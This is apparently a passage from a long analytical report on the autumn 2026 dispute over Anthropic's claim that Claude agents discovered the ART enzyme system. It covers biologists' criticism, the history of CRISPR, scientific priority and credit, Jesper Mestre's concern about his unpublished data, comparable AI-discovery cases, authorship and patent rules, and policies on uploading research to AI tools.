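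Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared the work would be more informative. If an older model also found ART from the same brief, Claude would not have needed his data. A failure would be harder to interpret, since older models are less capable agents and might miss the array for that reason alone. Mestre's team has used Claude since about 2023, and a model from before then would be far too weak. A model trained after the team began using Claude but before it noticed the repeats would be more practical, but Mestre would have to establish when the team noticed them.

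Anthropic could avoid part of this problem by testing only the step where the agent chooses what to read. It could give Mythos 5 several hundred RTs from many kinds of genome, including ART's, and record which ones the model examines more closely. An older Claude model and a model from another company could do the same task. If Mythos 5 kept choosing the jumbo-phage enzymes before seeing any of the DNA around them, and the other models did not, Mestre's suspicion would look considerably stronger. If all the models chose them at similar rates, the results would give an estimate of how often an agent reaches the array without help, which is the most important missing figure in the likelihood calculation.

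## September and October 2026: how other scientists judged the claim

Biologists were arguing about the announcement before Mestre spoke to the press. On 23 September Dario Amodei posted on X about a "Claude-led discovery", and Lucas Harrington, a CRISPR researcher, criticized the announcement there the same day. The two posts were about three hours apart, based on the times encoded in their identifiers. Harrington's post spread widely, and the chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed it, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. Harrington doubted that finding something like ART counts as a discovery, whoever does it first, so his objection had nothing to do with Copenhagen.

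### Whether an unexplained pattern is a discovery

Harrington wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. He did both as a doctoral student in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. He was a first author of a 2018 study that found Cas14, a group of very small CRISPR enzymes, in DNA from uncultivated microbes and showed that one of them cuts single-stranded DNA.

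How easy the first part is depends on where the searcher starts. Someone already looking at an ART array could hardly miss it, and Seth Shipman's remark that many researchers knew of "these systems" suggests that some had seen at least part of it. Someone starting from 1.9 billion protein clusters has to find the array first. Yoon and colleagues call the expert inspection of sequences a bottleneck, while Harrington's argument implies that the bottleneck is laboratory work. Both can be right. The agents wrote 19 reports in less than a day, but a laboratory may need years to explain one new system, so faster searching could mostly add to the systems waiting to be explained.

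Feng Zhang was more welcoming. Recul reports that he called the work "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. His own laboratory had found repeat arrays in phages and shown that they encode RNA guides, so he was well placed to judge whether ART was worth pursuing. He was describing a promising lead, though, and nothing he said conflicts with Harrington's view.

Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were early and did not demonstrate gene editing or explain in detail how the system works. Anthropic concedes this, describing the system's function as unknown. The biologists and the company therefore agree about what the experiments showed, but disagree over whether it was enough to justify the word "discovers" in the announcement's title.

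James O'Donnell set out a similar standard in an article of 28 September, which MIT Technology Review published in Japanese two days later as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). He describes three steps that could lead to a breakthrough. ART is at the first, which is finding a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme. The other two are working out what the enzyme does and getting it to do something useful.

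The steps don't always come in that order, though. A system can be discovered, and even put to use, before anyone knows its natural purpose. In 1984 biologists found the odd DNA that retrons make. By 2014 a laboratory at MIT was using retrons to write changes into bacterial genomes, but biologists didn't show that retrons defend bacteria against phages until 2020. Few would say that retrons were undiscovered before then.

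### The same question in the history of CRISPR

Anthropic itself invites a comparison with CRISPR, by pointing out in its announcement that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat.

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene of *E. coli* and found five copies of a 29-letter sequence beside it, spaced 32 letters apart. They described the arrangement at the end of their paper and wrote that they did not know its biological significance. Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in 1993 and then looked for them in other species. By 2002 biologists had named the arrays, noticed that *cas* genes tended to sit beside them, and detected small RNAs that came from them, but they still didn't know what any of it was for.

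In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food-ingredients company Danisco provided the proof. They exposed a yoghurt bacterium to phages and found that the survivors had added new spacers matching the phages' DNA. Inserting such spacers into a bacterium made it resistant to the matching phage, and removing them eliminated the resistance.

Five years later Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could make the protein Cas9 cut a DNA sequence of their choice by giving it a new RNA. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius published similar results a few months afterwards. In early 2013 several groups, including Zhang's, reported using Cas9 to edit human cells.

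Doudna and Charpentier, who made CRISPR into a tool, won the biggest prize, the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *CRISPR gets an AI upgrade*, Nover describes CRISPR as "the gene-editing method" that won it. Barrangou and Horvath had shared Canada's Gairdner award with Doudna, Charpentier and Zhang in 2016, and Mojica was among the winners of the Albany prize in 2017. Ishino usually appears at the start of the histories but shared none of these prizes. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* calls Doudna "best known for co-inventing the CRISPR system", though bacteria had the system long before anyone turned it into a tool.

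Scientists fought over credit for CRISPR even though the main papers were published and dated. In January 2016 Eric Lander, the president of the Broad Institute, wrote a history of CRISPR for the journal *Cell*. Vence reports in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* that critics harshly criticized the article, and that it did not disclose the Broad's stake in a patent dispute over the technology.

That dispute depended on how much Doudna and Charpentier's side had achieved by 2012. Sherkow (2025), in *A Bare Hope of a Result*, recounts that in September 2018 a US appeals court found that their side had no "reasonable expectation of success" in March 2012 in eukaryotic cells, which make up plants and animals. The court therefore upheld the patent office's decision to treat editing in those cells as a separate invention. The two sides were still in court in 2025. If the move from bacteria to animal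 cells was that uncertain for a well-understood enzyme, Amodei's suggestion that ART might one day be used to edit genes is very speculative.

On this timeline, ART is somewhere near 2002. Anthropic's team has identified a family of similar systems, a gene that goes with the array, and RNAs that come from the array. That is well beyond Ishino's single array, but the team has no experiment like Danisco's. By Harrington's standard, CRISPR would not have counted as a discovery for twenty years. This seems too strict, because nobody could have explained the repeats without first knowing about them. Still, the history supports his view that explaining them was harder than finding them, and the Nobel committee rewarded later work.

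The comparison also makes ART look more promising than it should. People remember the 1987 paper because of later discoveries about CRISPR. In the same decade, biologists described other repeats in bacterial DNA, such as the REP elements of *E. coli*, which microbiologists know mainly as a way to tell strains apart. An unexplained repeat is much more likely to turn out like the REP elements than like CRISPR.

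### How much of the work was Claude's

Ilya Finkelstein told CNN that AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The experts he had in mind were presumably the senior molecular biologists who co-wrote the technical report.

"Grunt work" is a fair description of collecting 200,000 clusters of RTs and scoring the genes beside them. It is a less fair description of the step that led to ART, in which an agent reading raw DNA noticed repeats that the scoring was not designed to detect and decided to follow them up. "Orchestrated by experts" is harder to assess. Doctoral students also work on problems that experts have chosen, and a student who noticed the array would still be the one who noticed it. Expert direction would greatly reduce Claude's part only if the experts had pointed the agents towards arrays or towards this group of enzymes.

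Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave Claude more credit. According to Recul's summary of his comments, he thinks the shift is real because an agent took a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. But he also said that the gap between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge" is "where most of the work lives". So Sudre is close to Anthropic on how independently the agents worked, and close to Harrington on how much they achieved. These are separate questions, because an AI can do something minor entirely by itself or contribute a small part of something important.

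O'Donnell's main complaint was that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves, when they could present them to scientists as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers. He writes that some people see this as at odds with how science works, because new knowledge more typically comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Asking whether Claude itself made a discovery leaves only two answers, breakthrough or failure, and neither describes ART well. O'Donnell accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it.

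He saw the same pattern in mathematics. Earlier in September OpenAI had announced that its agents had solved a problem with a million-dollar prize. *Scientific American* then published an article questioning whether it was the problem that really mattered, without arguing that the solution was wrong. This case is clearer than ART, because a correct proof settles a problem however much mathematicians care about it, whereas Anthropic's agents found a new problem and left it open.

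The microscope comparison also has a flaw, since a microscope doesn't choose what to examine. Anthropic's agents opened new tasks during the search, decided which candidates deserved a report, and departed from the planned analysis in ART's case. Calling them tools therefore stretches the word, but calling them discoverers leaves out the biologists who chose the enzyme family, reviewed the reports and ran the experiments. O'Donnell's emphasis on collaboration is probably more accurate than either label.

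Harrington suggested that AI companies set a high standard now for what they call a discovery, so that everyone appreciates how important it is when an AI discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. O'Donnell doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic would take this advice while their chief executives were trying to outdo each other.

Anthropic could concede most of these criticisms and still have a good case, because the agents chose what to pursue and did so at a scale that is tedious for people. A biologist who needed ten minutes to judge each of the 3,564 families of partner genes would take 594 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work. The agents took 21.5 hours. This estimate excludes the 200,000 RT clusters, which would take a person nearly 17 years to inspect at the same rate, because the agents didn't inspect them one by one either. The agents would then have saved only a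 few months, but Anthropic could repeat that saving with every new family of enzymes it searches.

The value of the screening depends on how many of the 19 reports lead to discoveries. Each one that doesn't takes up laboratory time, which is much more expensive than an agent's time. Constantin reports that the agents compared ART with known systems and searched the literature before filing their report. These checks should remove some of the weaker candidates, but they could not have found an unpublished draft in Copenhagen.

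### How the coverage changed

The headlines give a rough idea of how the story changed in a little over three weeks.

| Date | Report | Claude's part in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Constantin | "found" an enzyme system whose job is unknown |
| 24 September | Reuters | "helped discover" the system |
| 26 September | The Express Tribune | "discovered" the system, according to Anthropic |
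| 28 September | The Irish Times | did it "really" make a discovery "on its own"? |
| 8 October | Hunt, for CNN | a "Claude-led" discovery that is "sparking controversy" |
| 16 October | Recul | "spotted" a pattern that a researcher says he saw first |

Constantin reported the main scientific caveats on the first day, and also that the preprint had not yet been peer-reviewed. Careful readers of that article would have learnt little more about the biology from the later criticism.

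Press coverage was about an enzyme until 26 September and mostly about Anthropic from the 27th. The Anadolu agency's article in The Express Tribune on 26 September reported the company's figures for the search, and on the 28th the agency reported Mestre's suspicions. MIT Technology Review covered Harrington's criticism and Mestre's in one article, which may have made them look more alike than they are. If Harrington is right that the pattern was the easy part, Mestre is claiming credit for something fairly small when he says he saw it first.

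Some coverage also overstated Anthropic's claim before questioning it. The Irish Times reported that a scientist had cast doubt on the claim that the company's AI "independently made a research breakthrough". Anthropic does claim that Claude worked independently, but it describes the find as "early results" at the start of its announcement.

By 8 October the press was covering the controversy itself. Hunt's headline put "Claude-led" in quotation marks, and the article included comments from scientists outside the dispute on both the biology and the AI. Recul's "spotted" is perhaps the best verb in the table, since it credits Claude with seeing the array but leaves open how important that was.

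The number of articles is a poor measure of how much evidence there was, because several outlets reprinted or summarised other outlets' stories, as a Cincinnati television station did with CNN's. Most of what readers learnt about Mestre's side came from a few interviews with one man.

### Changes to Anthropic's page

Anthropic also edited its announcement during these weeks. A version last modified on 7 October already had the shorter title, which appears in browser tabs and search results and omits "with CRISPR-like repeats". The page was still in the news section of the website then, so its later move to the research section does not explain the change.

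The description that search engines can show under the title also changed. In September it was a stock sentence about Anthropic as an AI safety and research company. By 7 October it was a sentence about the result, in which Claude's agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". The change did not soften an earlier claim about ART, and Anthropic had already conceded on the day of the announcement that the function was unknown.

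The opening paragraphs hardly changed, and both versions include the phrase about high-level direction and the comparison with CRISPR. Anthropic corrected "hotspring" to "hot spring" in the passage about Yellowstone.

The version of 28 October keeps the new title and description. Anthropic first changed them at some point between 23 September and 7 October, which may have been before or after the Times published Mestre's objections.

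## Who gets credit when an AI finds what others had seen but not published

Mestre says his team knew of the repeats by September 2025, months before Anthropic formed the group that found ART. Anthropic still has priority under the usual scientific convention, because it published first. But it might owe the Copenhagen team some credit, depending on how its agents found the array.

### How scientists decide who was first

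Priority normally goes to whoever first makes a finding public in enough detail for others to check it. Before there were journals, scientists often had to choose between keeping a finding secret and getting credit for it. In 1610 Galileo managed both by sending his correspondents an anagram of a sentence about Saturn, which let him prove the date of his observation later. A journal article both publishes a finding and dates it, and biologists now generally accept a preprint for the same purpose. Anthropic's date is therefore 23 September 2026, when it released its technical report, or at the latest 11 October, when the preprint appeared on bioRxiv.

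The order of publication can differ from the order of the work. Virginijus Šikšnys submitted his paper on Cas9 in April 2012, about two months before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs, but a journal rejected it and their paper came out first. He shared the 2018 Kavli Prize with them, but not their Nobel Prize.

People often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, and Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, later argued that they are the normal pattern. The best-known case involved unpublished work. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay describing natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for twenty years without publishing. Darwin's friends had both men's work read at one meeting in London, including part of an essay Darwin had written in 1844. The botanist Joseph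 Hooker had read that essay years earlier and could vouch for it. Mestre would need similar evidence, such as a colleague who read a draft in 2025 or a file whose date he couldn't have changed.

Without evidence, a claim to have been first can sound like boasting even when it is true. When János Bolyai worked out a non-Euclidean geometry, Carl Friedrich Gauss replied that he could not praise it without praising himself, because he had reached the same results long before. Gauss's papers largely support his claim, but histories usually credit Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky, who published their work.

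Scientists can also credit unpublished work by thanking a colleague in the acknowledgements or citing a "personal communication", for which journals usually require the colleague's written permission. Scientists can do either only if they know whose work it was.

### Whether only the first to publish should be rewarded

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises Merton's argument that priority should be taken seriously because recognition from peers is the one reward science as an institution can give. Tying that reward to publication encourages scientists to share what they know. The philosopher Michael Strevens adds that a second discovery of the same thing benefits society much less than the first, so it makes sense to reward it less. Using publication to settle priority is also practical, because a publication date is easy to check and anyone can claim after an announcement to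 have had the idea already.

The main objection to the rule is that it rewards haste. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology and found that scientists finished the most promising projects faster and did them less well because they feared competitors. A second discovery also has some value as a check on the first. The rule favours whoever has the most resources, which matters more when one side can run hundreds of AI agents overnight and the other is a doctoral student.

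In practice, scientists don't apply the rule as strictly as this debate suggests. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure were only slightly less likely to publish, and their papers received about 20 per cent fewer citations. Since 2018, the journal *PLOS Biology* has considered papers from teams beaten to publication by up to six months. Mestre's team could therefore still publish on ART, and its paper could be the more important one if the team's drafts explain what the system does.

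AI could make it common for scientists to lose these races. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, told journalists that agents can keep making discoveries from humanity's accumulated knowledge without seeing scientists' private data (张, 19 October). If he is right, one sensible response is to post short preprints earlier. A two-page preprint in 2025 with a picture of the array would have given Mestre's team priority. A team that isn't ready to share could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. Like Galileo's anagram, a hash proves that its owner had the text by a certain date. Other scientists learn nothing from it, though, so there is little reason to give it the same credit as a publication.

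### If the agents found ART independently

If Mestre's team saw the array first and Anthropic's agents later found it without help from the team's data, Anthropic would keep priority and would have done nothing wrong. Its statement that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array would have been an honest mistake.

Anthropic would still owe the team a correction if the team produced dated evidence. A sentence in a revised preprint would be enough, and bioRxiv lets authors post new versions. How much credit the sentence gives the team should depend on how much of the system the evidence covers. Anthropic could also offer to publish alongside the team, as Darwin's friends arranged for Darwin and Wallace, though scientists would consider this generous but not required.

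Mestre's team would owe Anthropic a citation in any later paper on ART, even if the team had already known everything in the preprint. Mestre has only raised a possibility about his data, so he would have no accusation to withdraw if the evidence cleared the company, but it would be fair for him to say publicly that it had.

### If the data influenced the agents without anyone knowing

In this case, some of the team's material reached the model, perhaps through training, and made an agent more likely to look in the right place, without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The usual conventions for giving credit don't cover this well, because people can't acknowledge a source they are unaware of.

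The nearest human equivalent is cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a memory for a new idea. In 1976 a US judge ruled that George Harrison had infringed the copyright of "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", although the judge thought he had copied it subconsciously. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the ruling wouldn't help Mestre in court. But the reasoning applies fairly well to credit. The original author deserves recognition whether or not the copier meant to copy, and the copier's intent mainly affects how much blame they deserve.

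*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that credit should follow "causal intellectual contribution", and suggests giving an AI system substantial credit if, among other things, the discovery would probably not have happened without it. One can apply the same test to Mestre's drafts. The team deserves a large share of the credit if the agents would have missed ART without the drafts, but an acknowledgement would be enough if the drafts only made an already likely find a little more likely. The test is hard to apply because the effect of a few documents on a large model is very hard to measure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that watermarks, which can mark a text as machine-written, don't help either. They depend on wording, and scientists earn credit for results, which can be reworded freely.

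Anthropic would owe the team an investigation as well as credit, and the team would have to show the investigators the relevant drafts.

Private conversations can also influence research in a subtler way. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science* by Tom Howarth, describes the worry that a company could analyse many conversations together to learn which problems scientists are working on, where they are stuck and what is close to a breakthrough. Removing names may not hide a small group that keeps asking about an unusual enzyme. Howarth presents this as a possibility and has no evidence that it happened in Mestre's case.

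Scientists' conversations with AI can be analysed in bulk. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They found that scientists developing a specific research question typically supply the idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. Their messages therefore often contain the part of the work that earns priority. A company that chose a research topic after seeing patterns in such messages would have learnt something from its users, but it would be hard to say which user deserved the credit.

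### If somebody used the data knowingly

In the last version, someone at Anthropic read the team's findings, understood them and steered the search towards them without saying so. Mestre has said he isn't alleging this, and Anthropic has denied that its molecular biologists can read users' conversations.

Some commentators wrote as if unpublished work had been used knowingly. Pharyngula's *The intellectual pick-pocket* (2026), a blog post from the day after the Times published its story, compares the case to a guest who joins a laboratory, sees its data, helps to write up its results and then suddenly publishes a grand paper. The guest remembers whose data it was, so the comparison describes knowing use well, but it is a poor description of a model that has trained on a huge mass of text and can't look up where any of it came from.

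A famous precedent in biology is James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. They wrote that they had been stimulated by "the general nature of the unpublished experimental results and ideas" of Maurice Wilkins, Rosalind Franklin and their colleagues. But they had used specific measurements of Franklin's, which had reached them through a report to a funding body. People still criticise them for that sentence because, although it acknowledges Franklin, it understates how much they had used.

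By that standard, Anthropic would have had to ask the Copenhagen team for permission before using the findings, and would probably have had to offer co-authorship. If it had already published, it would have to issue a correction naming the team and describing what it had taken. The team would have to do little beyond citing whatever Anthropic had added, such as the RNA measurements.

A user's consent to training would be a weak defence, because a scientist who lets a company use a draft to improve its product has not agreed that the company's biologists may publish the draft's main finding as their own. US research-misconduct rules count taking another person's ideas or results without appropriate credit as plagiarism, but a finding of misconduct requires that somebody acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An influence that nobody knew about would not usually count as misconduct.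 The rules also cover only federally funded research, so they would not apply to Anthropic if, as seems likely, it paid for the ART work itself.

### Google's test with José Penadés

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of language models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tested it on a question his team had already answered in unpublished work. The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that spread in particles resembling phages. Each makes its own capsid, the protein shell that holds the DNA, but needs a phage's tail to get into a new cell. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so it was odd that nearly identical cf-PICIs turned up in many species.

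Penadés's team had found that the capsids can pick up tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched this mechanism. The system took about two days. Penadés reacted much as Mestre later did. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, "because otherwise I can't believe what I'm reading here", according to a *New Scientist* article that the forum user brianpeiris reposted. Google told him it didn't.

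The explanation lay partly in what he had given the system. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the models received only the research question, the study's introduction and its reference list. The results were still secret because of a pending patent. But the system also had a 2023 paper in which the team described how these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the theft happened only inside a cell that the phage was infecting. They later found that capsids could also pick up loose tails outside cells. The system may have ignored the assumption that had limited the researchers. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said.

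It is a little uncertain how many hints Google's AI co-scientist had. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* lists the system's sources as web searches, papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually". Those documents may have been the introduction and the reference list, in which case the accounts agree.

Nobody fought over credit, mainly because Penadés had set the test. He knew what he had given the system, had finished the experiments, and published the comparison with Google's researchers as co-authors. Mestre had none of these advantages when he read Anthropic's announcement. The test shows that a scientist can be astonished by a match and still find an innocent explanation in his own published work. It offers less reassurance about ART, because in accounts of the test the missing step was a fairly small extension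 of the 2023 paper, whereas no published paper on RTs is known to describe an array like ART's.

### The Erdős problems and Navier–Stokes

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, said that the model had found solutions in the literature and defended this as useful in itself.

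GPT-5's search was useful because some of the papers were obscure, and finding them gave their authors credit they had been missing. OpenAI's staff made the mistake of assuming that what was missing from one man's list was unknown to everyone. Anthropic was more careful with ART, since its agent searched the literature and the company wrote only that Claude "appears to be the first". OpenAI's staff could also have avoided their mistake by reading the papers GPT-5 had found, whereas Anthropic had no paper by Mestre on ART to read.

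The episode is weak evidence of what AI can do now. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they did so more or less autonomously. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

The Navier–Stokes case is closer to Mestre's. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent a year on related equations with a lot of help from AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster published their progress shortly before OpenAI's announcement and asked whether their work in Codex could have contributed to OpenAI's result. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that OpenAI denied any ties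 to other research. According to Research POP, OpenAI later said its investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. This answer is more specific than the one Anthropic has given Mestre because it addresses particular users and a particular result, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account.

Buckmaster was generous with credit himself. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), signed only "a worried Belgian researcher", says that Buckmaster traced the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OPENAI" as its author, so readers can't tell who devised the strategy or what the agents did. Anthropic's preprint is better in this respect because it names six people who can answer questions about it.

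Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding. Anthropic announced ART twelve days later.

### Authorship and inventorship

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, scientists had to decide whether an AI could be an author. Chemistry World reported in 2023 that several papers had already listed ChatGPT as a co-author and that the *Science* journals had banned all text from such programs. The journals later relaxed that ban, but they and other major publishers still don't accept an AI as an author.

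Many medical and biological journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). These require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and originality, and that authors must disclose how they used AI. Claude could plausibly meet the first two conditions for ART, but not the requirement to be accountable.

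Anthropic's preprint is consistent with these rules, since all six authors are human and its title discloses the use of AI agents. The rules would also make it awkward to add Mestre as an author in the case of unknown influence. He didn't help write the paper and might not want to answer for it, so an acknowledgement or citation would fit better.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) agrees that AI agents don't qualify as authors and objects to calling them "scientists". He argues that people who use the agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what they contributed and answer questions about the research. By this standard, Anthropic's authors have a duty to answer Mestre's questions about how the agents found the array, whether or not his data played a part.

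Other writers disagree about who should get the credit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects whoever created an AI system to hold the responsibility and the credit for its results, at least initially. This rule would be simple to apply, but it could give an AI company credit for work by thousands of scientists who use its product. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of an "unfair centralisation of credit and financial reward" and proposes tracking where each contribution came from, so that a program could divide the credit. For ART, this would require a record of which training documents affected which of the agent's decisions, and nobody can yet produce such a record reliably for a large model.

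*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* doubts that such rules can be enforced, because people hide their use of AI when admitting it would count against them. It cites thirteen experiments in which participants trusted people less if they disclosed using AI than if they said nothing. A company that sells the AI has the opposite incentive. Anthropic benefits if readers think Claude did most of the work, so a disclosure rule for Anthropic has to guard against overstating the AI's part as well as hiding it.

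Patent offices have mostly reached the same answer as the journals. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court and the European Patent Office have ruled similarly. In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a human conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and complete idea of it. The more Anthropic attributes to Claude, the harder it might be for the company to name a human inventor on a patent application.

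This may not matter for ART as it stands. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural DNA is not patentable just because somebody has isolated it, and an applicant must also show what an invention is useful for. A gene-editing method based on ART might qualify, if anyone develops one. The reports on the dispute don't mention a patent application, though patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months.

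Mestre's unpublished drafts would be of limited use in a patent dispute. Under the old US rules, which governed the CRISPR dispute, the first to invent could win, but applications filed since March 2013 generally favour the first inventor to file. Anthropic's announcement also counts as prior art in Europe, so the team could no longer patent there what it disclosed. A US procedure allows an inventor to challenge an applicant who took their invention, but the inventor also has to file an application and prove that the applicant got the idea from them. It is unclear whether storing a draft on a company's server would count as telling the company about the invention.

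### Rules on putting unpublished work into AI tools

The strictest rules protect other people's work, so they would not have stopped Mestre from uploading his own drafts. The US National Institutes of Health banned its grant reviewers from using generative AI to assess applications in June 2023. 张 reports that Britain's Wellcome Trust and other funders forbid reviewers to upload confidential applications to AI models. The UK Research Integrity Office's *AI in research* gives similar advice to journals' reviewers and editors, partly because some platforms keep what users submit and have people read it.

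The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, fit Mestre's case much better. They advise researchers not to upload unpublished or sensitive work to an online AI system unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse the data, for example to train models. The guidelines are not binding, and Mestre's team was already using Claude when they came out. He could also argue that Anthropic's consumer terms gave him such an assurance until Anthropic changed them in August 2025.

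Universities also have their own rules about sharing data with AI tools. In 2023, for example, Harvard told its staff not to enter confidential data, including non-public research data, into publicly available AI tools. Many universities buy accounts whose contracts restrict what the AI company may do with the data. Whether Mestre broke any rule at Copenhagen would depend on the university's policy at the time and on which account he used. The Slack messages and shared folders he connected to Claude may also have contained colleagues' unpublished work, which he would have needed their agreement to share.

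Hardly any of these rules apply to Anthropic as the recipient of the data. Funders and universities can discipline the scientist who uploads a draft, but the company's duties come mainly from its own terms and from privacy law, which doesn't cover an observation about phage DNA because it isn't personal data. This leaves a gap, because the scientist carries nearly all of the responsibility for information that only the company can trace afterwards.

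Some scientists have become more cautious. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, told journalists that she uses AI only to check code for errors, after replacing variable names with generic labels. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland forbids his students to upload protected information to commercial models. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, warned that even opting out of training may not keep information safe. Howarth's more moderate advice in *Science* includes checking the exceptions for feedback and safety review, keeping records outside the company's platform, and running an open-weight model on one's own computers for the most sensitive work. Mestre would have benefited most from the separate records, because they could help establish what he knew and when.

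No journal, funder, university or government appears to have changed its rules because of the ART dispute. The closest thing to an official proposal is a *Nature* editorial published on 16 September, a week before Anthropic's announcement, which urged AI companies to work with scientists on reliable and transparent ways of assigning credit. Pennock's review appeared in its journal on 7 October but had been online since 15 September. Howarth's and 张's articles are journalism and discuss Mestre's case directly. Mestre's requests for explicit consent, clear retention periods and auditable access are the most specific proposals to come out of the dispute, and Anthropic has not publicly responded to them.
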